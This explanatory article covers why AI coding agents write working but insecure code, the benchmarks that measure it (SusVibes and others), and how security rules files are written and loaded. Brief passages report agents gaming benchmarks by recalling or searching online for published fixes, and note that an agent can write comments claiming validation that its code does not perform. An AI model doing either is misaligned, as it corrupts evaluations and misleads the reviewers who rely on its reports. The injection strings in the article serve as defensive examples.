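# Security rules and checks that make AI coding agents cautious about their own code

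## Why coding agents write code that works but is not secure

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a software project, edit files and run commands until it has finished a programming task. Widely used examples are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the editor Cursor. The software around the model is called a scaffold. It supplies the model's tools, standing instructions and working loop, and the same model can do noticeably better in one scaffold than in another. The user describes what the software should do, and the agent writes the code, runs it, fixes what fails and hands over the result. Accepting that result with little or no reading of the code is commonly called "vibe coding".

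Code written by AI coding agents mostly works, but much of it is open to attack, although no attacker was involved in writing it and nobody asked for anything unsafe. Researchers and companies have responded with security rules that the agent reads before it writes code, reviews and automatic checks afterwards, and methods that revise the rules when the agent's code fails. To judge these measures, readers need to know what "works but is not secure" means, which a very small program can show.

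### One function and two kinds of test

Suppose a developer asks for a function that looks up a customer by username. The shortest solution pastes the username into the text of a database query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + username + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

For the username alice, the database returns Alice's record. But the database receives a single piece of text, and nothing in it marks which part came from the programmer and which from the visitor. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the query returns every user in the table. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of types of software weakness. The standard repair is a parameterized query:

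```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (username,))
```

The program now passes the query and the username to the database separately, so the database treats the username as a plain value whatever characters it contains.

A functional test checks that the code does what the task asked. Here it might store a record for Alice, look her up and check that the result matches, and both versions would pass. A security test checks that the code withstands a particular attack, in this case by submitting the string above and requiring that no rows come back. Only the parameterized version would pass that test.

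A third version refuses any username that contains an apostrophe, which stops the attack but also locks out users with names like O'Brien. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) reports this kind of mistake by Qwen3-Coder-30B, which was asked for a JavaScript function that stores user-supplied values in a web response header. Unaided, the model never checked for line breaks, which an attacker can use to add their own header lines. When given relevant entries from the CWE catalogue, it blocked the attack, but in four of five samples it also restricted the language header to a single language and so rejected valid lists such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`.

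### Two measures, and how one of them can mislead

Code can pass functional tests and fail security tests, or the reverse, so a study needs to record both results for every attempt. Let P be the share of all attempts whose code works, meaning it passes the functional tests, and let J, the working-and-secure rate, be the share of all attempts whose code passes both kinds of test. J/P is then the secure share of working code. The rate of passing security tests alone is useless as a score because an attempt that implements nothing passes all of them, as Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*.

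The secure share can also mislead, because it can rise when no program has become safer. If 60 of 100 attempts work and 40 of those 60 are secure, P is 60%, J is 40%, and the secure share is 40/60, or 67%. Suppose the developer then adds a security rule to the agent's instructions, and its only effect is that 15 of the 20 insecure programs stop working. P drops to 45% while J stays at 40%, so the secure share rises to 40/45, or 89%. One might still prefer a broken program to an exploitable one, since somebody will notice the broken one, but that benefit is different from having secure code.

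By contrast, a rule that repairs the same 15 programs leaves P at 60% and raises J to 55%, for a secure share of 92%. The useful rule and the destructive one differ by only three points in secure share but by fifteen in J.

J can flatter too. If a stronger model gets 90 of 100 programs to work and 60 of them are secure, J has gone up by 20 points, and a third of the working programs are vulnerable, exactly as before. So a claim of improvement needs J together with P. (Names vary between papers, which causes some confusion: "SecPass" means J in some and the security tests alone in others.)

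### SusVibes, and what agents of 2025 scored on it

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, the benchmark that most of this field refers to. SusVibes consists of 186 feature requests from open-source Python projects and covers 79 CWE types. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and a reference solution is about 175 lines long.

To build the tasks, Zhao and colleagues collected more than 20,000 commits (recorded changes to a project) that had fixed known vulnerabilities over the previous ten years. They dropped every commit that didn't change the project's tests, since it could not contain a test for the vulnerability. For each remaining fix, they took the version of the project just before it, in which the feature worked but was still vulnerable. One agent removed the feature from that version. A second wrote a request for the missing feature that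 described its behaviour without mentioning security. A third compared the request with the repaired code line by line. If the repair went beyond what the request called for, the process started again with more code removed.

Both test suites were then run on three versions of the project to confirm the design. The version without the feature had to fail both suites, the old vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. Finally, people read the security tests and rewrote those that would have rejected a safe solution only because it differed from the original fix.

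In the published results, which cover models from 2025, SWE-agent, a research scaffold, got the most features to work when paired with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked on 57.0% of the tasks but was both working and secure on only 11.8%, so roughly four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. None of the twelve pairings of scaffold and model produced code that was both working and secure on more than 12.9% of the tasks. These runs already included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried more specific hints, which raised the rate of working and secure code only to about 15% and reduced the number of working solutions.

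The denominator problem appears in the same results. Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent had a secure share of 36%, well above Claude's 21%, but its code worked on only 18.3% of the tasks, perhaps only the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the models again using only the tasks that all of them had solved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still came out ahead, at 30.4% against 18.3%. Solving fewer tasks therefore does not fully explain its advantage, but Claude would still have given a user more features that both worked and were secure.

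Every SusVibes task comes from a place where a human programmer made a security mistake, so the original human code would score a J of zero by construction. These percentages measure how agents perform on these known problem cases. They do not measure how often agent-written code in general is vulnerable, or show that agents are worse than people.

### Scores in 2026

Agents have since improved a good deal at making features work, but less at making them secure. The longest run of comparable scores comes from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a public leaderboard with 200 tasks that extends SusVibes. On it, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, run in February 2026, reached a P of 55.3% and a J of 7.8%. By late April, Cursor with GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and 24.0%. J had roughly tripled, but more than seven in ten working solutions were still vulnerable. Cursor with Claude Opus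 4.6 has the same P but a J of 11.2%, so agents that are equally good at making code work can differ widely in how often that code is secure.

Endor Labs is a security company that sells a product for this problem, so its scores call for some caution. Its article on the leaderboard, *Agent Security League*, puts an uncertainty of two to three points on each score, based on ten repeated runs on a subset of 20 tasks. The lead of GPT-5.5 in Cursor over the same model in Codex (24.0% against 22.4%) is therefore too small to rely on, though the gap to Opus 4.6 is large enough. A more awkward problem is that the projects' own fixes are public. *Recall Not Reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reported that some newly measured scores were too high because agents had reproduced these fixes from memory or found traces of them in the workspace. The gap between P and J remained after the re-evaluation. Wang,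 Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, likewise found that agents frequently searched the internet for the original SusVibes fixes, and had to forbid it. Such leaks raise J, so the real performance is more likely below these figures than above them.

The broadest recent measurement, from October 2026, avoids part of the problem by cutting the agents off from the network. Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and turned each into three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing a missing file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The request never mentions security, and the security tests attack the running program. Six models from 2026 produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best J, at 25.1%, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Alibaba's Qwen team contributed to the benchmark and one of its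 models drafted the tests, but that model ranked in the middle.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code considerably improved the results of three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working code. Some of the failure therefore comes from not asking for security, but most of it remained after the request was added.

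Other results fall in the same low range. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) reports a P of 51.4% and a J of 6.9% from its own run of Codex with the smaller open model Qwen3.6 on 48 SusVibes tasks. It also cites a best J of 23.8% on the C and C++ tasks of *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Results on small exercises are very different. CWEval has 119 tasks, each with a solution of about ten lines. Al Mamun and Uddin report that on these tasks Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, given instructions that stressed security, wrote working code 94.2% of the time and code that was both working and secure 86.7% of the time.

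| Tasks | Scaffold and model | P (%) | J (%) | J/P (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 186 tasks | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 | Zhao and colleagues |
| SusVibes, 48 tasks | Codex, Qwen3.6 | 51.4 | 6.9 | 13 | Guo and colleagues |
| SusVibes-based, 200 tasks | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 11.2 | 13 | Endor Labs |
| SusVibes-based, 200 tasks | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 | Endor Labs |
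| Last Secure Code Benchmark, 450 tasks | Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 28 | Wu and colleagues |
| CWEval, 119 small tasks | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5, security prompt | 94.2 | 86.7 | 92 | Al Mamun and Uddin |

The security prompt cannot fully explain the result in that last row, because with a comparable reminder GPT-5.6-Sol reached only 46.2% on the harder tasks. The amount of code to write is not an obvious explanation either. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, agents that rebuilt a large part of a project secured it at least as often as agents that filled in one function. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, including its vulnerability, whereas an agent starting afresh chooses its own checks. Whatever the explanation, a good score on short exercises is weak evidence about work inside a real project.

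### Why passing tests conceals the flaw

In one attempt that Wu and colleagues traced from start to finish, the model Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a missing Java file that imports archives uploaded by users. The specification required it to parse each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. The agent read eleven other files for context, wrote a 207-line class and compiled the project. It then wrote its own test program, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and extended its checks from 27 to 33. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the YAML library's default loader creates the kinds of object named by tags in the uploaded text, and an attacker can write those tags. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader for the same entries and passed all the tests.

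Kimi-K3 tested its code extensively, but only with archives that a well-meaning user might upload, including damaged ones. Functional tests sample the inputs that somebody expects, so they miss attacks that use inputs nobody anticipated.

Some vulnerabilities don't affect a function's output, so tests that only compare outputs miss them. In a SusVibes task from the web framework Django, an agent had to write the function that verifies a password. The secure version runs a dummy verification when an account has no usable password, so that every login takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Its answer was correct, but the difference in timing could let an attacker work out which usernames exist.

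Wang and colleagues studied how agents that avoid such flaws differ from those that do not. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B in the same scaffold on SusVibes and annotated the tasks for which both had produced working code. The less secure agent planned and tested for the hidden security requirement less than half as often, and tended to stop once the functional tests passed. Across tasks, the difference in security between the two models correlated with differences in writing protective code (0.65) and planning for the risk (0.50), but only weakly with differences in security testing (0.19). These correlations come from comparing two models and cannot show that making an agent plan would make its code secure.

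Wu and colleagues found that secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as vulnerable ones, and that the model that secured the most tasks used the fewest steps. If that holds generally, security depends less on extra work at the end than on choices made while writing the code, such as which YAML loader to call.

That also helps to explain which flaws survive. In the same trial, the six models secured about 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is a check on the code being written that careful programmers include anyway. The figure was 0.7% for tasks about exposing private information and 2.4% for tasks where an attacker can make the server send requests to forbidden addresses. In both of these cases, the defence is a policy (who may see what, which addresses are off limits) that appears neither in the request nor, often, in the nearby code. Wu and colleagues suspect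 that training agents to pass tests contributes to this. Zhao and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing when Gemini 3 Pro, in SWE-agent, more than doubled its predecessor's rate of working code while its security on shared tasks rose only 1.3-fold. The suspicion is reasonable, but no experiment here isolates the effect of training.

### Why human review catches little of it

A competent reviewer would recognise the vulnerability in a query with a username pasted into it, but only if they read the code. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes how earlier tools expected the developer to inspect each suggestion, whereas in vibe coding the developer accepts the code and passes the error message back to the agent when something breaks. This kind of vulnerability produces no error message, so that process doesn't catch it.

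Agents also draft a growing share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Guo and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that this share rose from 17% to more than 40% between March and September 2026. They also cite an earlier study by Li, Zhang and Hassan, in which 58.2% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories received no explicit review. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a record, so the share that nobody read is at most 58.2%.

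Reviewing the code doesn't guarantee that it is secure either. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote insecure code more often than those without one. It also cites evidence that developers trusted the assistant's code more than their own. An experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in security, so it is disputed whether that earlier generation of assistants made code less secure. The misplaced confidence matters more for review, because people check code less carefully when they already trust it.

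Some of these flaws have reached released software. *VibeGuard* cites a Georgia Tech tracking project that had traced 74 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. That is a small number relative to the amount of code involved, but it includes only flaws that someone found, published and traced to a tool.

### What it means for an agent to be cautious

If functional tests and reviewers don't reliably stop insecure code, the agent's working routine needs another safeguard. In this setting, a cautious coding agent is one that consults security rules before writing code, checks the code afterwards, and holds it back until the checks pass, regardless of what the model believes or whether it worries.

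Before writing the username lookup, a cautious agent might open a rule on database access that requires parameterized queries for any value from outside the program. After writing the code, the agent would reread it to check it against that rule, or a separate program would scan the file for queries assembled from pieces of text. The project's automatic pipeline would then run the injection attack and reject the change if any rows came back.

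Each step can fail. The agent may never open the rule, the scanner may flag harmless code, and the pipeline can only run attacks that someone thought to include. Much also depends on how the rule is worded. If it had only told the agent to reject special characters in usernames, the agent could have followed it exactly and still locked out a user named O'Brien.

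## What a security rule says and how specific it must be

Rules for coding agents usually sit in a rules file, a text file in the project that the agent reads as standing instructions. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Teams can write their own rules or use ready-made sets published by several organisations, which differ a good deal in how detailed they are.

### The same danger in short and long rules

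Rule sets can be compared by how they handle SQL injection, the attack on the username lookup. Secure Code Warrior, a company that trains developers in secure coding, released a free set of short rules in June 2025. *Setting the Standard* (Holt, 2025) illustrates the style with "In this project, we never concatenate SQL strings." The set has separate rules for web front ends, back ends and mobile apps. It leaves out advice on particular languages or frameworks because, according to Holt, rules use up the limited text a model can take in at once, and general practices fit many projects without dictating their design.

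The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a similar list in *Secure Vibe Coding* (Huang, Harkati and colleagues, 2025). The list calls for parameterized queries in all database access and forbids building queries by joining strings.

Cisco's Project CodeGuard goes into far more detail. Cisco made it open source in October 2025 and later gave it to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (Santos, 2026, *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI*). One of its rules, *Input Validation & Injection Defense*, has eleven parts and applies to files with any of 24 extensions. For SQL, the rule calls for parameterized queries everywhere, including in stored procedures, and for database accounts with as few privileges as possible. It also includes a worked example in Java.

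Some of that extra text covers cases that the short rules miss. Suppose visitors can choose which column sorts a list of customers. A placeholder in a query can stand for a value but not for a column name, so an agent told only to "parameterize everything" can't comply, and the obvious alternative is to paste the column name into the query. Project CodeGuard's rule allows such names only from a fixed list.

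The drawback is that an agent writing a username lookup in Python also receives advice on Salesforce's query languages, staff directories, operating-system commands and a weakness found only in JavaScript. To limit this, Project CodeGuard keeps only a few rules permanently active, such as the ban on writing passwords into the code, and lets the agent open the others when it needs them. For example, its index directs an agent working on authentication to one file on multi-factor login and another on sessions and cookies. Bartlett, in *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, reports a Cisco trial in which access to 22 of the rules reduced the number of weaknesses that scanning tools found in GPT-5's code.

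The cloud security company Wiz divides its rules by framework instead, with separate files for Flask and Django in Python, React and Node.js in JavaScript, Spring in Java, and ASP.NET Core. The argument is that languages have different weak points. Memory errors are especially common in C and C++, while Python programs more often rebuild objects from untrusted data, the mistake Kimi-K3 made with the YAML loader. Wiz recommends small rules that teams can combine, totaling fewer than 500 lines. It used Google's Gemini model to write the rules from a prompt containing this advice, but reports no test of how well they work.

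A rule's length, however, doesn't determine how specific it is. "Never concatenate SQL strings" is four words long and specifies exactly what to avoid. The Cloud Security Alliance list also contains the instruction to "validate and sanitize all user input", which is hardly longer but doesn't define what counts as valid. An agent could follow it by writing code that rejects the name O'Brien because of the apostrophe. Project CodeGuard's much longer text calls for a list of permitted characters for free text, but leaves the agent to decide whether the list should include an apostrophe.

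### Instructions to reason about risk and admit doubt

Huang and colleagues also offer a template for writing rules, called R.A.I.L.G.U.A.R.D. after the initials of its eight blocks. Most rule sets describe the finished code, whereas much of this template describes how the agent should proceed. Their example is a developer who asks the agent to add a login feature.

| Block | What the rule's author writes there | Login example |
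|---|---|---|
| Risk First | The security goal and the danger behind it | Password theft, unauthorized access |
| Attached Constraints | What must never happen, even in a demo | No passwords stored as plain text |
| Interpretative Framing | How to read vague or casual requests | A plain request for a login still calls for secure password storage |
| Local Defaults | Standing choices of this project | Two-factor login is required |
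| Generative Path Checks | Steps to reason through before writing | Hash the password, store the hash, add the second factor |
| Uncertainty Disclosure | Whether to ask, decline or warn when unsure | Ask which kind of second factor to use |
| Auditability | Comments that record security decisions | Note which hashing method the code uses |
| Revision + Dialogue | How developers can question the result | Invite a review for vulnerabilities |

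Local Defaults could help with the policy weaknesses that agents handled worst, because a line in the rules file can specify, for example, which addresses a server may contact.

The case for Risk First is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that the more secure of two models planned for hidden risks more often, which fits Risk First, but they did not test telling a model to plan. Huang and colleagues give no measurements for their template.

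Uncertainty Disclosure depends on the agent treating a question as open. The question in the login example is clearly open, since the project requires a second factor but doesn't say which. Nothing in Kimi-K3's task indicated an open question. The default YAML loader read the files correctly, so an instruction to ask when unsure might never have applied. If the agent works unattended, there may be nobody to answer, so the rule's author has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop or continue with a warning. The template doesn't specify which.

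Comments meant to make code auditable can mislead reviewers, because an agent can write "input validated with schema" above code that validates nothing.

The login example also contradicts itself, which is an easy mistake to make in a long rule. Risk First requires hashing passwords with Argon2, but two later blocks use bcrypt. Both are established methods for storing passwords, but an agent given both instructions would have to pick one, and a reviewer could not tell which one the project's developers wanted.

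A more serious omission is that the template, which has plenty of room for prohibitions, reserves none of its eight blocks for what the code must continue to accept, such as the apostrophe in O'Brien.

### The parts of a rule

Guo and colleagues do reserve a place for it. They split a rule into a statement, the situation in which it applies, the check that must hold there, and the behaviour that must stay allowed. A rule can also carry examples, links to related rules and a record of its source, but only the statement is compulsory. A full rule for the username lookup might read as follows:

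- Statement: keep outside values separate from the text of database queries.
- Situation: the code runs a query that uses a value from outside the program.
- Check: the program passes the value to the database as a parameter.
- Allowed: every username that the task permits, including O'Brien, still finds its record.

Guo and colleagues put the relation between the parts into a formula. Let σ be any place in the code, a the situation, k the check and v the allowed behaviour. The code satisfies the rule when

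for every σ: a(σ) ⇒ (k(σ) ∧ v(σ))

The formula means that wherever the situation occurs, the check must hold and the allowed behaviour must still work. The rule does not apply elsewhere. Without a, the rule would apply to all code, and the agent would have to work out where it matters. Without v, a function that refuses every username would satisfy the rule, since nothing dangerous would reach the database. The parts are ordinary sentences, so the agent, rather than a program, judges whether a situation matches and whether the check holds.

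Published rules usually supply only the statement. A model could fill in the rest, but its additions might make the agent worse. When Guo and colleagues started from a set of rules that a model had written, the agent did worse than with no guidance, because the rules led it to reject valid input. That was one early run with one model, so it doesn't show that Wiz's Gemini-written files have the same fault, but it is a further reason to test them.

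A poorly defined situation can do as much damage as a missing one. One rule in the study, learned from tasks about exposing private information, directed the agent to fill in a template's placeholders with Python's `str.format` function. The rule applied to any template with placeholders, which included a different group of tasks that used web-page templates with doubled braces. Python treats a doubled brace as a literal brace, so Codex turned `Hello, {{name}}!` into `Hello, {Alice}!`.

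On those tasks, the share of code that both worked and was secure fell from 69% without guidance to 46% with the library that contained this rule. The share of working code that was secure stayed at 100%, so that measure alone would not have shown the loss. Runs in which the agent opened the rule failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the other runs. The agent chose when to open the rule, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but the broken braces leave little doubt about the cause.

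### A redirect rule and the address //evil.com

Guo and colleagues follow one rule about redirects, labelled RD-03, through several versions. Many websites send visitors back to the page they came from after they log in, and keep that page's address in the login link, as in `/login?next=/account`. If the site accepts any address there, an attacker can send out a link to the genuine login page that then redirects visitors to a copy of the site built to steal passwords. The CWE catalogue lists this weakness as number 601, open redirect.

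RD-03 began as a bare statement taken from published guidance. With that version in its library, the agent wrote code that redirected visitors to any address. A revised version specified that the rule applies when a redirect's target comes from the request. This description names no task, function or field, so it fits any program that redirects visitors this way.

The revised rule also had a check, but an early form of it let the target `//evil.com` through. An address that begins with two slashes leaves out the "https:" at the front, and the browser supplies it from the current page. The visitor therefore leaves the site, although the address looks much like a local path. Here is an illustration of how a reasonable-looking check can miss it:

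```python
if target.startswith("/"):
    return redirect(target)
```

This check correctly accepts `/account` and rejects `https://evil.com`, but it also accepts `//evil.com`. Reminding the agent to follow the rule would not have helped, because it had already read RD-03 and written a check. Banning all redirects would have stopped the attack but broken the feature, so the check had to become more precise while still accepting ordinary local addresses such as `/account`.

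On 20 test tasks about open redirects, Codex wrote working and secure code in 35.5% of runs without guidance, 41.0% with the original published rules and 49.0% with the final revised library. That library contained many revised rules, so the whole gain can't be attributed to RD-03. The share of tasks on which the code worked also rose, from 44.5% to 49.5%, so the improvement didn't come from insecure programs no longer working.

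### Six levels of guidance

Guo and colleagues tested how specific security rules need to be by giving coding agents the same kind of advice at six levels of detail. They used Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the open model Qwen3.6, on short Python tasks that each targeted one type of weakness. Each agent attempted each task five times at each level, with the guidance added to its prompt.

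Much of the material came from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose *Secure Coding Practices* list 218 principles for human developers. The examples in the table come from a task that stores users' data in a cache. The cache has no size limit, so an attacker can fill the memory until the program fails.

| Guidance | Example for the cache task | Runs with the weakness (%) | Drop (points) | Statistically supported |
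|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | | |
| One-line reminder | Follow best practices for security | 25.3 | 2.2 | no |
| All 218 OWASP principles | "Validate data length", among others | 24.2 | 3.3 | no |
| Only the relevant principles | Check range and length, shorten long strings | 23.3 | 4.2 | no |
| Principle restated for the class of code | When callers add data to a lasting shared store, limit the number and size of entries; keep accepting data within the limits | 16.7 | 10.8 | yes |
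| Guidance for the task | Store the data only if the cache and the data are below fixed maximums, otherwise return False | 6.9 | 20.6 | yes |
| Description of the reference fix | The same, with limits of 10,000 entries and 1,000 items | 8.1 | 19.4 | yes |

A run counts as having the weakness when its code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, so breaking the code also lowers the count. Guo and colleagues observed little loss of working code with the restated principle, so it lowers the count mostly by fixing the weakness.

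"Supported" means that the 95% interval around the drop lies entirely above zero. The tasks came from only 14 sequences, so the experiment could have missed small benefits, and the reminder and the OWASP principles may help a little. Each interval compares one level of guidance with no guidance at all. Restating the relevant principle reduced the weakness by 6.6 points more than quoting it unchanged, but Guo and colleagues give no interval for that difference. The steady fall down the table makes a real difference between those two levels plausible but does not prove it.

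Reducing the 218 principles to the few relevant ones lowered the rate by less than one point. It should have helped much more if the main problem had been useful advice getting lost in a long list. At least on these tasks, the wording of the advice seems to have mattered more than its length. The short rules that Secure Code Warrior prefers may still save money and space, but just shortening a general rule is unlikely to make it effective.

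The most specific guidance worked best but is the least practical. Someone has to write it for a single task, already knowing what the vulnerability will be. That person could write the check almost as easily, and the guidance would be no use on the next task. Guo and colleagues included these levels only to show how far guidance could go.

Even the restated principle had an advantage, because the researchers knew each task's type of weakness and chose the matching principle by hand. In ordinary use, an agent has to find the right rule on its own.

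Earlier research found that general prompts helped more. Wiz cites a study in which adding the word "secure" to a prompt reduced the density of weaknesses by 28% for GPT-3 and 43% for GPT-4, although a prompt that named the most common CWE types reduced it further. In another study, telling the model that it was a security-aware developer cut the risk of vulnerable code by about half. Wiz doesn't report whether the code still worked, so some of these gains may have come from programs that did less. The models are also several generations old.

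### Whether agents have the knowledge and fail to use it

Guo and colleagues conclude from the experiment that the agents had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it. If so, a good rule works mainly by getting an agent to apply that knowledge to the code it is working on, though the evidence only partly supports this.

When Guo and colleagues showed coding agents a failing security test for their own code, the agents fixed the problem without breaking the program in 85.7% of cases. The message did not name the weakness or suggest a repair, but it included the input that caused the failure, the expected result and what the code had done instead. An agent that sees `//evil.com` in a failed test no longer has to think of the attack. The fix rate therefore shows that the agents knew how to defend against an attack once they had seen it, but not that they knew beforehand the attack was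 possible.

Guo and colleagues also point out that the necessary advice was already public. They used Claude to judge whether a developer who followed the OWASP principles would have avoided the weakness in each task, and the judgment was yes for 19 of the 27 tasks (70%). A second model, from OpenAI, gave the same judgment on 25 tasks and rated the other two as only partly covered. Yet giving agents those principles had no measurable effect.

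That disagreement shows a problem with the word "restated". "Validate data length" doesn't cover how many entries a shared cache may hold. A rule to limit that number adds a requirement, so some of its benefit may come from the added content rather than from a better connection to existing knowledge. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

The results for this type of weakness can also be read in both ways. On ten test tasks about unlimited storage, Codex never produced code that was both working and secure, either without guidance or with the published principles. Once a situation and a check were added to the principle, it did so in 68% of runs. Codex evidently knew how to write a limit, but the tasks had never asked for one, and a programmer who hasn't been told to limit a store may reasonably leave it open. The share of runs that produced working code also fell, from 81% without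 guidance to 69% with the improved rule.

Stronger models may need less explanation, so a rule that is too vague for one model may be specific enough for another. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, the one-sentence request nearly doubled the rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code that worked and was secure. That would have been very unlikely if the model had lacked the relevant knowledge. The reminder given to the much smaller Qwen3.6 had no clear effect. The tasks and measures were different, so the two results can't be compared directly, but they are a reason not to treat the six-level results as a fixed scale.

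In larger projects, general security rules lack some of the knowledge an agent needs, and better wording can't supply it. Guo and colleagues examined 30 SusVibes tasks on which Codex had produced working but insecure code even though it had a library of rules. About half of the tasks required knowing how the project enforces security, such as the permission rules of Wagtail, a system for managing website content.

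In a case from Jinja, a widely used program for generating web pages, Codex followed a security rule correctly but still left a vulnerability. The function writes the attributes of an HTML element, such as `title="Welcome"`. Codex escaped the attribute values, meaning that it neutralised their special characters, as the usual rule on output requires. But the rule did not cover attribute names, and a name containing a space lets an attacker add a second attribute, which can run a script in the visitor's browser. To prevent such failures, Guo and colleagues propose rules that name a project's own validators and permission checks, though they have not yet tested these rules.

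## How rules reach the agent while it works

A security rule can only affect code if its text is in the model's context when the model writes that code. The context is everything the model works from: its standing instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. Its size is limited, and every new session starts with a fresh context, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains for Claude Code. Coding tools therefore have to add the rules again each time, which they do in four main ways.

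| Way of delivery | What enters the context, and when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | The whole file, at the start of every session | The model has the rule but does not apply it, or a size limit cuts the rule off |
| Rules attached to certain files | The rule, once the agent reads a matching file | The pattern misses the file, or matches so many files that it selects nothing |
| Skills, or documents listed in an index | A short description at the start, and the full text if the agent opens it | The agent never opens the text, or opens it after writing the code |
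| Rules served as tools | The tools' names and descriptions at the start, and the full text if the agent calls the tool | The agent never calls the tool, or somebody has changed what the tool returns |

The person who set up the project decides when a rule appears if it is in a rules file or tied to a file pattern, while the model decides when to use skills, indexed documents and tools. Leaving the decision to the model saves space in the context window, but the model then has to recognise a danger before it has read the relevant rule.

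### Rules loaded in every session

Codex can combine several rules files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts at the project's top folder, walks down to the folder it is working in, and takes at most one file from each folder. It joins the files in that order, so those closer to the work come later and override the general ones. By default it stops adding files once they reach 32 KiB, or about 33,000 characters. A long general file at the top can therefore cause Codex to leave out a more specific one at the bottom, such as a file on how the payments code queries its database. At 60 characters a line, a file at Wiz's recommended maximum of 500 lines would nearly reach the limit.

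CLAUDE.md can import other files, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the imported text at launch too. Splitting a long CLAUDE.md into imported files therefore makes the instructions easier for people to maintain but doesn't reduce the amount of context they use.

Rules files are now common. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 60,000 open-source projects that use AGENTS.md. But *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that only about 4.4% of the instructions in the rules files for the Cursor editor concern security.

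It is also unclear how much a rules file improves an agent's work in general. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, and test and explore more as a result, but do not complete significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions on up to 17 tasks from real Python projects: no file, a file that was always loaded, and files to open on demand. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of its attempts without a file and 56% under each of the other conditions. Codex succeeded in 59% without a file, 57% with the always-loaded file and 53% with files to open on demand. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take at least 120 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

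Both studies measured whether features worked, so they could not have detected a security benefit. Security may also require different knowledge. Khatri examined the attempts that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked programming skill rather than information about the project. A rules file is more useful when secure code depends on a project's own policies, which the task description often leaves out.

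Keeping a rule in the agent's context at all times does not enforce it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and examined how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce through a built-in control. For example, a permission setting can block `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, but no built-in control can enforce "Never put customer secrets in logs" because the model must judge what counts as a secret. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely it had to match. This estimate covers only the rules that Yan's search found, about two thirds of the security rules in the files.

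The two kinds of rule look the same in the file, and a developer who writes one isn't told whether anything will enforce it. The built-in controls act on commands, file paths and network access, so they can't check whether a query is parameterized. Some other program has to enforce rules about the code itself.

### Rules attached to certain files

Claude Code also lets a team attach a rule to a pattern of file names. The independent guide claude.nagdy.me gives the example of a rule that requires every endpoint in the TypeScript files in `src/api` to validate its input with the Zod library. Such a rule enters the context when the agent reads a matching file, while a rule without a pattern loads at launch.

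Reading a file triggers the rule, so an agent that creates a new file in `src/api` without first opening another file there may write the whole endpoint before the rule appears. This matters because new endpoints are the most likely to lack validation.

A file's type is also a poor guide to which security rules it needs. The username lookup and a function that formats dates might both be in Python files, but only the lookup needs a rule on SQL injection. Project CodeGuard's rule on injection covers 24 file extensions, so it would load in almost any project. Folder patterns can be more selective if the project keeps its database code in one place.

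### Skills and documents the agent opens when needed

Guo and colleagues' library puts only an index into AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Each entry gives a document's name, what it covers and when to open it. The documents are stored alongside the index in the project, and the task prompt instructs the agent to read the relevant ones before writing any code.

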